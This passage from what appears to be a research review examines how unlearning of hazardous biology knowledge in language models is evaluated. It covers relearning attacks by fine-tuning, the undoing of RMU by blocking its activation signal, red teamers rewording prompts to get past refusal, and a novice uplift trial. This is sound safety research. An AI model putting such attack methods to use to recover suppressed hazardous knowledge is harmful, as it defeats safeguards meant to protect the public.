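Much recent work measures how long a model takes to relearn removed knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found, using questions about invented authors, that models relearned the answers after enough training whichever unlearning method had been used, so it compared how fast they did so. Speed also needs a baseline, which is the time a model that never had the knowledge takes to learn it from the same text.

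The speed at which a model recovers knowledge also doesn't show whether that knowledge was removed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model contains no information about the excluded data, yet recovers it in a single training step. The attacker supplies the missing information, and the model happens to be in a state from which it learns quickly. A model can also retain information but be slow to recover it. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that RepNoise had supposedly protected, searched widely over training settings, and reached about the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model.

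*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several unlearned models on some WMDP biology questions and tested them on others. None of the unlearning methods prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. However, some WMDP questions share information, so the models may have learned part of what was tested from the training questions.

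Some newer defences do better, at least against small attacks. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), three passes of relearning raised the biology score of an NPO version of Zephyr-7B from 26 to 51 per cent, while the version made with the paper's own method stayed at 26. Three passes is a short attack, and the learning-rate results are a reason to test a wider range of attack settings before trusting the defence. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* made a fairer comparison because its models had nearly equal scores before the attack, and its addition to an existing method still reduced how much knowledge relearning recovered. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that relearning is much slower if the developer trains a second model to imitate the unlearned one and releases that instead.

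These gains are much smaller than those from leaving the material out of training. Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology.

On three base models, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that the methods that looked best before fine-tuning showed the largest recovery of knowledge after it. This is partly because a model that has lost more performance has more to regain. Even so, a developer who chose a method by its direct score, or by its resistance to a few prompts, could easily choose one that hides knowledge well but removes little of it.

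### Which attacker to plan for

Researchers disagree about how much these results matter, largely because they have different attackers in mind. The dispute over RMU is a good example.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from the summer of 2024, examined the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. RMU adds a random signal to the model's activations on hazardous text. Blocking that signal made the model write coherently again. It also restored about 71 per cent of the score the model had lost on biology questions and 45 per cent of the score it had lost on cybersecurity questions. Based on the scores RMU's creators published, the restored biology score would be about 54 per cent, which is higher than a model could get by always choosing the longest option.

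Nathaniel Li, who helped create RMU, replied that the original paper mostly considered customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's own service. These customers never hold the weights, and the developer can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning. The paper had therefore tested RMU only with GCG and with classifiers trained on the model's activations. A later comment, apparently from another author, added that the paper had acknowledged RMU's weakness to white-box attacks and included an experiment on it.

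The arrangement that Li described may be practical. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents K-FADE, an unlearning method whose effect does not survive fine-tuning. But the developer can save K-FADE's change to the weights and reapply it after a customer's fine-tuning, which restores the effect. A developer who does this should measure the success rate after reapplying the change, since customers will use that version of the model.

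Li was also unsure whether RMU should count as unlearning or as robust refusal, and suggested that "circuit breaking" might describe it better. The note's lead researcher answered that refusal resembles a classifier placed in front of the model, and an attacker can trick that classifier, whereas unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the ability itself.

On the evidence, RMU combines robust refusal with unlearning. Scale AI's red teamers could sometimes avoid the disruption by rewording their prompts, much as people get past refusal. But blocking the random signal left 29 per cent of the lost biology score unrecovered. The note attributes this to deeper unlearning, although an imperfect repair would also explain it. If RMU is mainly robust refusal, a multi-turn success rate measures how often people get past the disruption and is not a good measure of how much knowledge the weights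 contain.

There is a strong case for judging a closed model, one available only through a chat interface, by its black-box success rate. Its users can only send text, so they can't use knowledge that only fine-tuning can recover. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removing the knowledge. A developer who insisted on resistance to tampering would have rejected every model in Che and colleagues' comparison that could still write well, including the representation rerouting model that prompts barely affected.

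This argument no longer holds if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Anyone with a copy can then fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A high success rate from conversation would still show that the unlearning had failed, but a low one would be almost no evidence of safety. Jang and colleagues described RMU as robust after attacking it with prompts, whereas Che and colleagues recovered about 30 points from their RMU model within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

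Che and colleagues also recommend tampering tests for closed models. Fine-tuning is a stronger attack than prompting, so a model that withstands it will probably also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet. But fine-tuning gives an upper estimate of what prompts can elicit. That estimate can be far too high, and nobody knows how close a future conversation will come to it.

Che and colleagues' results suggest a wide gap between what prompting and tampering can extract, since prompts raised RMU's score only to 34 per cent and tampering raised it to 57. Scale AI's experiment suggests a narrower gap, because people got answers to half the questions from an RMU version of the same base model, while six automated attacks together got answers to a quarter. Developers of closed models therefore have good reason to test with both human conversation, which better estimates what users can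 extract now, and fine-tuning, which gives some warning of what a more skilled questioner might extract later.

### From a recovered answer to a dangerous project

Li and colleagues call WMDP a "proxy measurement", and even a genuine success on it is only a correct answer to a question that specialists considered safe to publish. Concluding that a model is dangerous requires assuming that the same attack would also recover more sensitive knowledge, and that this knowledge would help someone do something they otherwise couldn't.

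The assumption about sensitive knowledge is plausible for a method that suppresses a whole subject in the same way. An attack that lifts the suppression from the WMDP facts will probably lift it from related ones, as the recovery across subjects in *Beyond Forgetting* suggests. But an attack cannot recover what the original model never knew, and most of these experiments used small models. A tester could check the assumption by also running the attack on the private WMDP questions, since the published comparison of private and public questions covers only direct questioning.

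It is harder to tell whether the answers would help anyone. A project needs many pieces of knowledge in the right order, while a success rate measures performance on individual questions. If a project required five facts and an attacker could recover each independently with a probability of 51.2 per cent, the attacker would recover all five only 3.5 per cent of the time. This calculation overstates the protection, because facts that are easy to recover may occur together and an attacker can look up some of the missing ones. The same success rate is therefore compatible with very different levels of help.

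The rate also doesn't measure what the attacker could have found without the model. An answer adds no danger if a search engine would have supplied it. Researchers can measure the added danger only by comparing how people do on the same task with and without a model.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and safety training but no scientific guidance. Staff assessed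 the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit, because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

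Other measures favoured the group with language models. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and more reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the team devised an analysis of all five tasks and estimated that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most reasonable reading is that language models helped modestly, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

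None of the models in the trial had undergone unlearning, and the team used them without safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests). The trial therefore shows roughly how much help unlearning could have removed. If full access to a capable model helped novices only modestly with laboratory work, recovering half of a smaller model's biology answers would probably not help them much more. This inference is limited to novices, the tasks tested and models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not test trained biologists, who might benefit more from learning a missing fact.

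The participants' difficulties show how a response can be graded a success without being of practical help. The models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the background to recognise bad answers or to know what to ask next. A grader with a reference answer doesn't need that background. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

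Language models help novices much more with tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but its confidence interval is for an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. On one test, which asked for long answers about virology, novices with models did no better than those without.

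Answering WMDP questions is more like these computer-based tasks than like laboratory work. A high success rate is therefore better evidence that a model could help someone study or plan than that it could help them carry out the work. Help with studying and planning still matters, because someone with laboratory training might need nothing else.

### Developers' safety evaluations

Developers' statements about biological risk often concern how much a model would help a person. O'Brien and colleagues quote three from 2025. Google DeepMind expected that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons. OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.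 Developers could use a multi-turn success rate on WMDP in judgements like these, but they would still need to test what people achieve with the model.

Che and colleagues point out that Meta's published accounts of its red teaming before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose weights are public, do not mention any tampering attacks. Red teaming through prompts alone could not have shown what people could recover from those models by downloading and fine-tuning them.
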